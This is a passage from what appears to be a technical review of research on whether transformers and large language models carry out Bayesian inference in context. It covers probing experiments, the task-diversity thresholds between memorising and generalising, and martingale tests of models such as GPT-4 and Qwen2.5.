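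The difficulty came from the changing names. With one arbitrary set of names throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits. One network learned to translate the changing names into numbers with 100% accuracy, but another that had to translate the names and then add the numbers reached only 18.6% accuracy after 150,000 training steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Changing names did no harm when the networks could recognise the class without arithmetic. An involution is a rule that undoes itself, so if 3 goes to 7, then 7 goes to 3. The networks told involutions from arbitrary bijections with an error of about 0.01 bits with either kind of name. Dalal and colleagues suggest that attention suits this task because it can find the earlier appearance of the current symbol and copy its partner, though they didn't look for an attention head that does so. The networks also distinguished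 involutions from rules made of three-step cycles. Neither of those classes contains the other, so the networks weren't just favouring the smaller class.

The networks failed on rules of the form ax + b modulo 17, even with fixed numbers. The error was about 1.1 bits with both 2.8 million and 25 million parameters. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the gradual curriculum that had helped with rotations, so better training might remove this limit.

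These failures count against the idea that a transformer contains a general Bayesian procedure that works on any set of hypotheses. Training seems instead to build a separate calculation for each family of rules, and the output matches Bayes' rule wherever gradient descent finds that calculation.

### Predicting a network's mistakes

A stronger test is whether Bayes' rule predicts a network's behaviour, including its errors, under conditions it wasn't trained for. Feder and Urbanke ran this test in October 2026 on transformers of up to 26 million parameters. They compared the transformers with a Bayesian predictor that is given the correct family of sources and prior, but not the source parameters for the current sequence.

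In one family of sequences, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table. After training, the researchers shuffled the token labels, which destroys the separation into two chains. A Bayesian predictor that assumes two chains cannot learn the new pattern, however long the sequence is. In one setting, after 1,024 tokens, its loss was still 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true probabilities, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher.

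In a second test, the probabilities changed partway through a sequence. Replacing both tables should increase the Bayesian predictor's loss by exactly twice as much as replacing one. The predicted increase was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the increase would also double for any predictor that treats the two values separately and symmetrically.

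A third test examined predictions after a token's first appearance, when the sequence has not yet shown what follows it. In one family, all contexts share a preference for certain tokens, so evidence from elsewhere in the sequence helps. Eight-layer transformers trained on that family came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Transformers trained on a family without shared preferences predicted almost uniformly, which is correct for that family.

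The networks fell short when the structure was harder to find. In another version, 16 labels stood for pairs, but the code changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of two-layer networks was 0.134 to 0.143 bits per token higher than that of the true probabilities. The excess was 0.124 for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs and 0.038 for the fully informed one. Eight-layer networks reached 0.040, but they also had more training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and training. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching a Bayesian predictor's loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior.

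### Reading a belief from the activations

Researchers looking for a posterior inside a network need to know what its activations should contain. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) works this out for three kinds of data. For exchangeable data such as coin flips, the activations should contain a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the hidden parameter, like the counts of ones and zeros. For data from a hidden Markov model, they should contain the posterior over the next hidden state. For data generated by one of several separate hypotheses, they should contain the posterior over those hypotheses.

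Linear probes on three-layer transformers largely confirmed this. In one task, points came from one of 784 possible rectangles, and after 50 points a probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time. With hidden Markov data, a probe decoded the posterior with 90.8% accuracy. Probes reached at most 80.8% accuracy for the state on the single most likely path, a related quantity that prediction doesn't require.

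Some of this success is almost guaranteed. If a network predicts a one with probability 6/34 after 32 flips, anyone can work out from that prediction that 5 of the flips were ones. A harder test needs cases where different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small process with this property. It outputs a 0, then a 1, then a new random bit, and repeats this cycle endlessly. Its hidden states are Z, O and R, named for whether the next token will be zero, one or random. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle initially gives each state a probability of 1/3.

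Suppose the first token is 1. State Z can't produce it, O always does, and R does half the time, so the weights are 0, 1/3 and 1/6. The process then moves on, from O to R and from R to Z. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives the new belief: 1/3 for Z, 0 for O and 2/3 for R. In general, if the row vector η is the belief and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, then

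$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The table continues the example and adds the activations of an imaginary network with only two numbers, u and v, in its residual stream.

| Tokens so far | Belief (Z, O, R) | Probability that the next token is 1 | Activations (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
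| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 0, 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0, 1 |

The same three formulas recover the belief from every row: R = v, Z = (1 − v + u)/2 and O = (1 − v − u)/2. Each is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so a linear probe could find it.

Three of the rows have the same next-token probability but different beliefs and different forecasts for later tokens. After 1, 0, 1, for instance, the next token is random and the one after that must be 0. If a network stored only its next-token prediction, these rows would have identical activations and no probe could separate them.

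Shai and colleagues ran this test on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs decoded from a transformer matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Distances between next-token predictions gave only 0.31. The probe needed activations from all the layers, because by the last layer the network had discarded distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token.

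In a second process, with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced the fractal. Shuffling which belief went with which input collapsed the map's output to a point, so the fractal didn't come from the fitting procedure.

A transformer can't compute these beliefs by applying Bayes' rule one token at a time, because an attention layer adds up contributions from all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one attention layer could do instead for the fractal process. The layer adds a separate correction to the starting belief for each earlier token, multiplying it by 1 − 3x for every step back, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other states. The feed-forward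 part then transforms the total into nearly the correct posterior.

With x = 0.15, each step back should multiply a token's influence by 0.55, and the attention weights of trained one-layer networks decayed as predicted. If x is above 1/3, the multiplier is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head should fail and two should succeed, and both predictions held. This is some of the best evidence on how a transformer approximates a Bayesian update, because the theory correctly predicted the effect of changing the architecture. The evidence covers only one-layer networks on one family of processes, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't fully explain the feed-forward step.

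### A posterior that does nothing

As the flight experiment showed, a probe can read a belief that the network hardly uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary systems. A hidden setting determines whether the right answer is the input bit or its opposite, and one example reveals the setting. Both systems correctly update their probability for the setting and report it when queried, but only the first uses it to answer. The second always returns the input unchanged, so it is wrong whenever the setting is "opposite".

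The internal evidence from the wind tunnels only partly closes this gap. Agarwal and colleagues found that removing any one layer from the bijection network raised its error more than tenfold, but removing a layer is a much cruder test than editing a belief directly.

Wu also argues that correct updating doesn't explain how a system acquired the concepts in its hypotheses, or show that the system believes a conclusion rather than working it out under a supposition. These limits matter for claims that a model understands causes, which is Wu's main subject, but much less here, since a network could calculate a distribution over five hidden states without understanding or believing anything.

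### From artificial data to text

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that the researchers trained the networks on Bayesian problems, using millions of clean examples and a log loss that rewarded the exact posterior predictive at every scored position. The networks' success shows that a transformer can carry out the computation and that gradient descent can find it. It doesn't show that training on web text has the same result, and the changing names in the rotation task show how easily a detail of the data can prevent that result. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound and leave the question about text open.

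*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used data closer to natural text. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, write 400,000 short documents, and nudged its activations at each token in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were ordered in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents without giving it any information about the nudges.

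A linear probe on this second network predicted the exact posterior over the eight directions with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the best possible observer and 12.5% for guessing. The R² was still 0.41 for a control network trained on text where the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. Most of the decodable information therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only a small part from tracking how they follow one another.

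In ordinary text, nobody knows the true latent variables. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the larger Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as a belief over three or more states would. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. None of the three random control groups passed this test.

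Only one of those five groups also had a positive score when Levinson steered the model with it. That group seemed to track grammatical person and scored 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36. The grammatical-person group also failed the prediction test in the interior of the triangle, where a mixture of states should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they are too weak to show that Gemma maintains posteriors.

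Dalal and colleagues also gave their involution task, as text, to five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' predictions became more certain as evidence accumulated, but the implied probability of an involution was off by 0.18 for GPT-4o, the best on this measure, compared with 0.004 for the small trained network. The measurements were rough, relying on either the five most probable tokens or 20 samples per position. The scoring also assumed a 50% chance that the rule was an involution, though the models were told only that it was a bijection. A perfect Bayesian who initially thought involutions unlikely would also have scored badly, so the gap could come from a different prior rather than faulty updating.

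## What decides whether training produces the Bayesian solution?

In most of the wind tunnels, nearly every training sequence came from a new latent task, so a network couldn't succeed by storing the tasks. If a limited set of tasks recurs during training, a network can store them, and it could then learn either of two Bayesian solutions.

Suppose every training sequence comes from one of three coins, with biases 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A memorising predictor has a prior that covers only these three coins. After 5 ones in 32 flips, it puts nearly all its weight on the first coin and gives a probability of 0.10 that the next flip is a one. A generalising predictor has the flat prior from the earlier coin example, and it gives a probability of about 0.18. Both predictors use the prompt to infer the task, which here is the coin's bias. "Memorising" means that the predictor has memorised the list of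 training tasks, not the training sequences.

The memorising predictor has the lowest expected loss on the training coins, so by the log-loss argument, training should favour it. But on a new coin with a bias of 0.3, it would settle on 0.5, the nearest match on its list, and more flips would not correct it.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested which of two solutions transformers learn for linear regression with eight unknown weights and up to 16 noisy examples per sequence. Before training, they drew a fixed set of weight vectors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and every training sequence used one vector from the set. One solution, the memorising predictor, averages the vectors in the set, weighted by their posterior probabilities.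 The other, the generalising predictor, is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the weights towards zero. It is the exact Bayesian solution when the prior is the full Gaussian.

With up to about 64 training vectors, an eight-layer transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new vectors. As the number of vectors grew, the network moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per vector moved it further from ridge regression below a task-diversity threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, and closer above it.

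Lack of data probably doesn't explain the result. In the standard run, each of 32,768 vectors would have appeared in about 3,900 sequences, which is more than enough to determine its eight numbers. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors, and training it for four times as long didn't change this. Imprecise memory of the vectors doesn't explain the result either. Raventós and colleagues let the memorising predictor consider a small range of values around each stored vector and chose the width that worked best, but the transformer still beat it on new tasks.

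The experimenters called the result non-Bayesian because the network had departed from the optimal predictor for its training data and had a higher training loss as a result. That name is a little misleading, since ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a wider prior. This prior is the distribution that the experimenters drew the tasks from, so nobody chose it afterwards to fit the behaviour. The experiment therefore rules out the simple view that a network's prior is its list of training tasks. It does not explain why a network that saw only a finite sample of tasks should behave as if its prior were the full distribution.

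### Generalisation that fades

A network can also learn the generalising solution and then lose it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a similar regression problem. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised in its training tasks, a pattern called transient generalisation. With 362 or more training tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

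Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes during training. They borrow a formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to neural networks. After $n$ training samples, the formula gives each solution a score, and the solution with the lowest score is preferred:

$$n \times \text{loss} + \lambda \log n$$

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, roughly the number of parameters the solution really uses. Suppose the memorising solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the generalising solution, but its λ is 20 higher. The generalising solution then has the better score up to about 20,000 samples. After that, the memorising solution has the better score, because $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$.

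The measurements partly support this account. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience appeared. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected. The formula also implies that memorisation should always replace ridge regression eventually, but above the threshold it never did. Finally, the formula describes a Bayesian posterior over the network's weights, whereas these networks learned by gradient descent, so it is only an analogy here.

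### Weighing two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into numerical predictions. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification task, and on draws from urns of coloured balls, which work like coins with more than two sides. They model the network's prediction $h$ as a weighted average of the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$:

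$$h = w\,M + (1-w)\,G, \qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)\log 2$$

If $w$ is 1/4 in the three-coin example, the prediction is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.18, or about 0.16.

The quantity η is the log posterior odds in favour of the memorising predictor. The first term is the evidence, where $N$ is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. For an ideal learner, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Neural networks use data less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of $N$, so the formula uses $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead.

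The second term comes from a prior that favours simple predictors. A predictor with complexity $K$ has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. To estimate $K$, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's program and any data it needs with four standard compression tools, then took the smallest compressed size in bits. Unlike the generalising program, the memorising program must include a table of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

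Early in training, $N$ is small, the prior dominates, and the network generalises. The evidence gradually builds up and tips the balance towards memorising. Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways, since it makes the memorising predictor more complex and also reduces its advantage in loss. Setting η to zero gives the switching time:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})\log 2}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

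This time grows faster than the number of tasks. On this account, a network above the task-diversity threshold might not have trained long enough to switch.

The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task number in each of 72 set-ups. The formula predicted the transformers' outputs well, including on the held-out combinations. Average R² was 0.97 for regression, average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and average agreement was 0.92 for classification. The predicted weight $w$ correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the network's measured position between the two predictors.

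This restores a Bayesian interpretation at two levels, because each predictor is Bayesian about the task and training acts like a Bayesian update about which predictor to use. Learning the generalising solution can then be rational for a learner that prefers simplicity, even though it doesn't minimise the training loss. The drawback is that β, which sets how strongly the learner prefers simplicity, is itself fitted to the network's behaviour. The account is still constrained in practice, because just three fitted numbers predict hundreds of held-back results.

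The formula also fails very early in training, and the tests of its fit used only sequences from the training tasks. It describes the network's outputs, not its internal workings. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, so they dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the generalising predictor. But in their longest runs, of up to 10 million steps, the switch came later than the formula predicted.

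Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing for the urn problem from the data alone, without fitted constants. In their version, each document is a string of words drawn from one of a fixed set of topics. The generalising rule is the add-one rule from the coin example, applied to word counts, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics. Memorising requires learning every topic's word probabilities. The best possible learner then has an excess loss of approximately

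$$\frac{\text{free parameters in the topics}}{2\times\text{training tokens}}$$

With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, there are 15,872 free parameters, so 1.6 million training tokens would leave an excess of only about 0.007 bits per token. Trained transformers followed both predicted scales. Generalisation appeared after the same amount of data regardless of the number of topics, and it faded once the training tokens sufficiently outnumbered the parameters. This supports the general picture more strongly than the fitted curves do, though only for data in which word order doesn't matter.

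### Two circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the two solutions inside two-layer transformers. They trained the transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

The generalising networks used an induction head, a circuit that spans two attention layers. The first layer copies information about each state into the position after it. The second layer finds the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states there. If state 3 has occurred ten times and state 7 came next six times, the circuit gives state 7 a probability of about 0.6 without needing a list of chains.

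The memorising networks used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence into one "task vector". The final feed-forward part combines this vector with the current state to output the next-state probabilities of the recognised chain.

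To test the task vector's role, the researchers took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the network while the network processed a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the first chain. Linear probes also indicated that the vector encodes a posterior over the training chains rather than the transition frequencies in the prompt. This is causal evidence, which most wind-tunnel studies lack, but it is incomplete because swapping the vectors doesn't show that a posterior split evenly between chains would produce an evenly split prediction.

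The memorising network contains a posterior over chains, but it can't handle a new chain. The generalising network handles new chains well, apparently by counting which states followed which. Its output approximates the Bayesian prediction without an explicit distribution over chains.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds, which helps reconcile the earlier results. The first, at about 94 chains, comes from a race during training between memorising the chains and forming an induction head. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but forming an induction head doesn't, and whichever circuit becomes useful first suppresses the learning of the other. When 64 networks were trained on 94 chains from different random starting weights, some formed the induction head quickly and others never did. Consistent with a race, slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and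 speeding up memorisation raised it about tenfold.

The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, is less certain than the first because it is extrapolated from how quickly the switching time grew. Between the two thresholds, networks generalise first and memorise later. Above the second, they seem to lack the capacity to memorise at all, which would explain why the generalising solution is no longer transient. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that decodes the task vector cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

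### What the gradient does to attention

A companion to the wind-tunnel paper asks how training builds circuits like these. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, calculate how the loss $L$ changes with the score $s_{ij}$ that decides how much attention position $i$ pays to position $j$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,\big(b_{ij}-\bar b_i\big)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the current attention weight, $b_{ij}$ is how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased, and $\bar b_i$ is the attention-weighted average of $b_{ij}$ over all positions. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5, with $b$ equal to −1 for the first and +1 for the second. The average is 0, so the gradients are −0.5 and +0.5. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so attention shifts toward the first position, where more attention lowers the loss.

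The vectors that attention combines, known as values, change at the same time. Each value moves in the direction that would reduce the errors at the positions that attend to it, with each position's influence proportional to its attention weight on that value. This creates a feedback loop in which a useful value receives more attention and then adapts further to the positions that attend to it.

Agarwal and colleagues compare this loop to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. They call the comparison interpretive. Their main experiment used one attention head and a Markov chain with eight symbols, and gave the values a learning rate ten times that of the other parameters. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 1.97, against 2.06 with a single low rate. If these losses are in natural-log units, as seems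 likely from their size, uniform guessing over eight symbols would give 2.08, so the run with the single low rate had hardly started learning. The comparison between the two runs may then show little more than the benefit of a higher learning rate.

The gradient formulas are exact, but they apply to attention on any task and don't specify which prior a network will acquire. They may explain why renaming the symbols in every sequence was so harmful in the rotation task. If the useful position or value differs from one sequence to the next, the updates largely cancel out and no stable circuit forms.

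### From artificial tasks to real text

Of the properties of training data that may affect whether training produces the Bayesian solution, the number of distinct tasks has the most support, with consistent results from several kinds of experiment. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always fell, but the test loss rose during training when there were few tasks and fell steadily when there were many. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that diversity can also speed up training, because the network first learns what the tasks share and then learns their differences more quickly. Diversity can also let a network generalise to tasks that had zero probability in training.

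Repetition and rarity seem to matter too. Raventós and colleagues cite work by Stephanie Chan and others, who found in a toy setting that in-context learning emerged only if the training data was "bursty", with items recurring in clusters, and included many rare classes. Both conditions make sense given the circuits above, since an induction head is useful only when something recurs within a sequence, and the network has little chance to store the answer for a rare class in its weights. Carroll and colleagues describe a later theory by Bryan Chan and others in which in-context learning is at first more accurate for rare classes, but loses this advantage as the network sees more examples of them.

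Ordinary text has much repetition and many rare topics. The thresholds can't be applied to it directly, because nobody knows how to divide a web corpus into tasks and count them. The regression and topic experiments also drew every training task equally often, whereas some tasks in real text are millions of times more common than others. A single language model could therefore have memorised the common tasks while relying on a general rule for the rest, and its implied prior would then vary from prompt to prompt.

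## Do large pretrained language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Nobody knows what prior a language model acquires from web text, so the posterior it ought to have can't be calculated. Researchers have instead tested for Bayesian updating in two ways. Some check whether a model's predictions have a property that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior. Others write down a Bayesian formula with a few unknown numbers, fit those numbers to some of the model's behaviour, and see how well the formula predicts the rest.

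### A test that needs no prior

A Bayesian's expected future belief must equal their current belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Someone who expects the next piece of evidence to raise their confidence, on average, should already be more confident.

After 5 ones in 32 flips, a Bayesian with a flat prior gives the next flip a 6/34 chance of being a one. If it is a one, the forecast for the following flip rises to 7/35, and if it is a zero, the forecast falls to 6/35. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average out to the original one:

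$$\frac{6}{34}\times\frac{7}{35}+\frac{28}{34}\times\frac{6}{35}=\frac{210}{1190}=\frac{6}{34}$$

Now suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.18 that the next flip is a one, then moves to 0.20 if it writes a one and to 0.16 if it writes a zero. Its average forecast after that flip is 0.18 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.16, or about 0.167. Its estimate of the coin's bias drops on average, even though the model made up the new flip. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) calls such shifts "introspective hallucinations".

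They state the requirement for any number of steps ahead. Given the first n observations, the forecast for observation n+k must be the same as the forecast for observation n+1:

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

This must hold if the sequence is exchangeable, because swapping two future flips doesn't change the sequence's probability. A Bayesian who thinks a coin has a fixed but unknown bias makes exchangeable predictions, whatever the prior over biases. A model that fails the test therefore can't be doing exact Bayesian inference of that kind.

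A model that fails the test could still be Bayesian on other assumptions. Someone who suspects that a coin's bias is changing may reasonably give heads a different probability on the 100th flip than on the next one. There is some reason for a language model to make a similar assumption, since people often make up the "random" sequences found in text. So a failure shows that the model either updates wrongly or treats the order of the flips as relevant, but it doesn't show which.

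Later work has adapted the property to other kinds of output. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to a model's successive answers to the same question, without assuming that the answers are exchangeable. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change during reasoning. If models that start above 50% tend to end higher still, the paper calls this belief entrenchment.

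### Short runs and long runs

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 (2.7 billion and 170 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, the prompt contained 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the model continued the sequence many times. The researchers checked whether the average flip drifted along these continuations, and whether any flip helped predict later changes. They ran the same checks on an exact Bayesian with a flat prior to see how much variation to expect by chance.

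Over continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian's 95% range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures from this range were more common over 100 flips. Some of them could come from rare errors that accumulate. A model that errs on 1% of flips has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues expected this problem, so they kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers.

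The failures in the other two experiments are harder to explain away, because the continuation was only half as long as the data. Given 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property over the next 50, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. The last experiment described 80 patients in words. Patients with a certain symptom had a 70% chance of having a disease, and those without it had a 30% chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed over the next 40 patients.

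A further check tested whether uncertainty falls at the correct rate. As a model sees more flips, its continuations should vary less in the coin bias they imply. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, this variation shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. That is fair for exact inference over exchangeable data, but it doesn't measure how far the models' predictions were from the right ones. They also suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on the coin task. If so, part of the failure came from instruction training rather than pretraining.

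### What sensitivity to order costs

Attention alone combines vectors without using their positions, so designers add a position encoding, which makes a token's effect on the calculation depend on its place in the text. Models need this to process language, but it also means that a 1 in third place can affect the forecast differently from a 1 in thirtieth place.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the result of the martingale tests but argue that the cost of the violations matters more than their existence. Their measure is the extra log loss that a model incurs compared with a Bayesian. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when it reads the examples in order g, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over many orders. Then

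$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J$$

where J is never negative and is the cost of relying on a single order. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 6/34, or 0.176, and a model gives 0.12 for one order of the flips and 0.24 for another. The model loses about 0.018 bits on average. The average of the two forecasts is 0.18, which loses less than 0.0001 bits, so nearly all of the loss comes from the order.

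Given 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits on the next flip and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011. Averaging over orders reduced these figures to about 0.002 and 0.001. (The averaged figures use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but this matters little when two forecasts are so close.)

Even an ideal Bayesian loses roughly 0.72/n bits after n flips because it doesn't know the coin's true bias. With its additional loss of 0.020 bits, Qwen2.5-7B predicts only about as well after 256 flips as an ideal Bayesian does after 30.

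With this many flips, the Bayesian forecast is also nearly identical to the raw frequency, so the comparison can't separate Bayesian updating from counting. Chlon and colleagues therefore repeated it with fewer flips. After four flips, the averaged forecast of Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency by 0.13 bits. Most of that advantage comes from not giving zero probability to an outcome that hasn't occurred. When the raw frequency was replaced with the add-one rule, which is Bayesian with a flat prior, the differences were much smaller and went in both directions.

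To test the role of position, the researchers restarted the position numbers at the start of each example in the prompt. This reduced the effect of order on Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts about 21-fold but raised its loss by 3%. On another task, where the first example had a special meaning, the loss rose more than fivefold. They also trained small transformers on coin flips with various position encodings. With no encoding, order had no measurable effect, so they concluded that order-sensitivity comes from the encoding and not the architecture. However, they had designed those networks to ignore order without an encoding. In an ordinary language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so order can matter even without an encoding.

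None of this refutes Falck and colleagues. Averaging over orders requires a separate forward pass for each order, so the averaged forecast comes from a procedure built around the model rather than from a single pass. The log-loss measure also scores predictions of real data one step at a time. A bias too small to matter at one step can still add up when a model generates 100 flips and treats each as evidence. The two results are compatible if these models make good next-step forecasts that don't match those of any single exchangeable Bayesian. In that case, the violations matter more to people who use a model to fill in missing data than to people who need only the next prediction.

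### How much each flip counts

Gupta and colleagues used coin flips to study the updating rule itself. Before seeing any flips, all the models they tested favoured heads. Describing the coin's bias in the prompt didn't help much, as models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the prompt said. Example flips worked better, and three were enough to make a clear difference, though even 100 didn't bring Llama-3.1-8B's predictions fully into line with a biased coin.

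The researchers then showed the models 50 coin flips with a 0.75 probability of heads, followed by 50 with a 0.25 probability. They modelled the forecasts with a modified Bayesian update that has one free parameter, γ. The standard update adds 1 to a running count of heads or tails after each flip. The modified update first multiplies both counts by γ, so older flips gradually lose weight if γ is below 1. If γ is 1, the two updates are the same.

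If γ is below 1, the combined weight of all past flips cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), however many there are. The last column of the table gives this limit for each fitted γ.

| Model | Fitted γ | Maximum weight of all past flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
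| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, and attribute most of the models' errors to bad priors. Given the table, that is hard to accept for a coin with a fixed bias. A predictor that gives 100 flips the weight of eight is updating wrongly, and one that gives them the weight of two barely accumulates evidence. But the coin's bias changed halfway through this experiment, and a Bayesian who allowed for such changes would also discount old flips. The fitted values might be higher if the bias had stayed fixed.

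Discounting also shows that passing the martingale test is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. Suppose the counts add up to S and the forecast for heads is p. After another flip, the expected count of heads is γpS + p and the new total is γS + 1, so the expected forecast is still p. The predictor therefore passes the test for every γ, even though it is sensitive to order and gives little weight to most of the data. It would fail the check on uncertainty, because its effective amount of data stops growing. That is at least consistent with the slow decline in uncertainty that Falck and colleagues saw in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

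Evidence is mixed on whether larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely. Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters), and the largest model was often worse. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) instead measured how consistently models revised the probabilities of statements when given evidence. Across five families of pretrained-only models, the larger and more capable ones were more consistent with Bayes' theorem.

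*BayesBench* tests seven instruction-trained models from the Llama 3 (3 to 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3 to 32 billion) families. Each model received 100 coin flips, one per conversational turn. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but their forecasts were often close to 0 or 1 where the Bayesian forecast was moderate. Smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 0.5. Showing the small models the same flips in a single prompt visibly changed their forecasts, so some of their error came from the format.

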